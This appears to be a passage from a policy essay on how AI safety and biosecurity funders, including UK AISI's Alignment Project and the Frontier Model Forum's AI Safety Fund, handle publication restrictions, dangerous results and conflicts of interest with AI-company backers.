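The Alignment Project has more money than the AI Safety Fund and focuses on AI alignment. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project chose 60 of more than 800 applications in its first round, with £27 million available in total. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, UK AISI told applicants to explain how they would share or apply their findings. When applicants asked about publication restrictions, the institute said it would decide case by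 case, depending on the type of project and the source of the money.

DSIT, the British government department behind the institute, published a template agreement for its own grants but warned that partners' agreements could contain different terms. An applicant might therefore not learn the rules until it knew who would fund it. Grantees give the project a worldwide licence to use any intellectual property they develop and to license it to others. Restricted work would need an exception, because otherwise the funders could pass on material that the researchers had agreed to withhold.

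Rejected applicants to the Alignment Project receive no individual feedback, which is understandable given that there are more than 700 of them. But a team that sent a deliberately vague proposal can't tell whether the reviewers thought the idea was weak or couldn't see enough of it. If the rejection showed whether reviewers had ticked a box marked "not enough information to judge", the team would know whether to offer a confidential review next time. That opportunity may not come soon, because UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

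| Funder or guidance | Publication | Unexpected dangers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTI guidance | Pre-publication plan | Pause and tell the funder | Computational work, and the cost of withholding |
| UKRI | Open by default, with responsible sharing | Tell the funder | Who decides whether to withhold a result |
| Wellcome | Policy covers dual-use publications | Tell the oversight committee and Wellcome | Any procedure for withholding a result |
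| AI Safety Fund, 2024 call | Open by default, with justified exceptions | Plan required in the proposal | What counts as a justification |
| Alignment Project | Case by case | No rule in the application guidance | Criteria for restrictions |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 biosecurity call | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | How to submit sensitive details |

None of these policies provides for a public total of restricted grants, so outsiders cannot tell whether funders are too hard or too easy on restricted work.

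### Should one side have to prove its case?

Many scientists would reject neutrality because they think openness should be the default. They would argue that outsiders find mistakes that insiders miss, that most research isn't dangerous, and that restrictions tend to stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. On this view, only researchers who want to restrict their work should have to justify their choice.

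Others would make caution the default, because nobody can take back a published method. Under NTI's guidance, for example, research on biological agents that could cause widespread harm should proceed only if the team can show that it will work safely, that it has minimised the remaining risk, that substantial public health benefits are likely in the near term, and that no safer research could achieve the same ends.

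Much of this disagreement is about how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose publishing a result would do B units of good if it is safe and H units of harm if it is dangerous, and withholding it would do neither. Publishing is better if the probability of danger is below B ÷ (B + H). With 10 units of good and 100 of harm, the threshold is about 9 per cent. It rises to about 33 per cent for someone who thinks outside checking makes publication worth 50 units, and falls to about 1 per cent for someone who fears 1,000 units of harm.

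A neutral funder can require both sides to state their numbers and defend them with the same quality of evidence. It can also reasonably start from openness for an ordinary study of chatbots and from caution for an experiment on a pandemic virus without being inconsistent, because the two have very different values of H. But the funder can't determine H just by being neutral. When there isn't enough evidence to settle it, someone still has to decide how much to fear a very unlikely catastrophe, and a fair procedure can lead to the wrong decision.

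The argument for caution applies to the research itself as well as its publication. Secrecy doesn't prevent laboratory accidents, and it may leave fewer people able to spot a careless procedure. A team that offers to withhold its results has reduced one danger, but hazard reviewers still have to decide whether the work should happen at all. NTI's demand for near-term benefits could exclude basic research that takes decades to become useful. That requirement may be right for an experiment that could start a pandemic, but it would be a poor rule for safety research in general.

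### Can a funder with ties to AI companies be neutral?

Some critics think that a funder can't be neutral if it takes money from the companies whose products its grantees study. In its 2024 call, the AI Safety Fund stated that it was independent of its funders and that criticizing them wouldn't disqualify a proposal. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund at the time. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and since then the Frontier Model Forum has managed the fund directly, as Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* explains. The Forum's founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, are also among the fund's backers. The fund may still keep its promise, but it no longer has an outside manager, which was the main structural reason to believe it would.

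Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total and lists their project titles. Several of the projects test the kind of AI systems that the Forum's members sell. Outsiders can therefore see who is working on what, including in biosecurity, but not which of the roughly 100 other proposals the fund rejected, or why.

The Alignment Project has a wider mix of backers, including governments and charities. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total, and Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and Microsoft also contribute. A panel independent of the research sponsors assesses full proposals, but each funder in the coalition may also score them by its own criteria. A company that did so could favour restricted projects whose results it would see before its competitors and critics, or avoid open projects likely to embarrass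 it.

A funder can deal with some of this through its rules. It can exclude companies from decisions about research on their own products, publish its reasons, and share results with sponsors no earlier than with anyone else, unless a sponsor needs time to fix a flaw. It can also let someone with no stake decide whether a result is too dangerous to release. If the funder follows these rules, critics can examine how it makes decisions as well as where its money comes from.

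Rules for judging proposals can't correct a biased choice of questions. A funder that called only for research on misuse by outsiders, and never for research on how AI companies behave, would favour the companies even if it judged every proposal perfectly. The rules also have no effect on researchers who avoid awkward topics because they hope to work at one of these companies or need access to its models.

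A funder that is independent of companies can still have conflicts of interest. In a small field, a foundation's advisers often know the applicants, and governments have secrets of their own. UK AISI states in its research agenda that its work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods and objectives. Its grantees may have good reason to accept this, but they can't fully know what their funder is trying to find out.

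Having several funders with different ties limits the damage from any one funder's bias, since a team that one rejects unfairly can apply to another. But it also gives bad or dangerous proposals more chances of approval. The Bio Funders Compact suggests that funders could share records of research they chose not to fund. That would help if the records explained the objection without passing on the dangerous idea.
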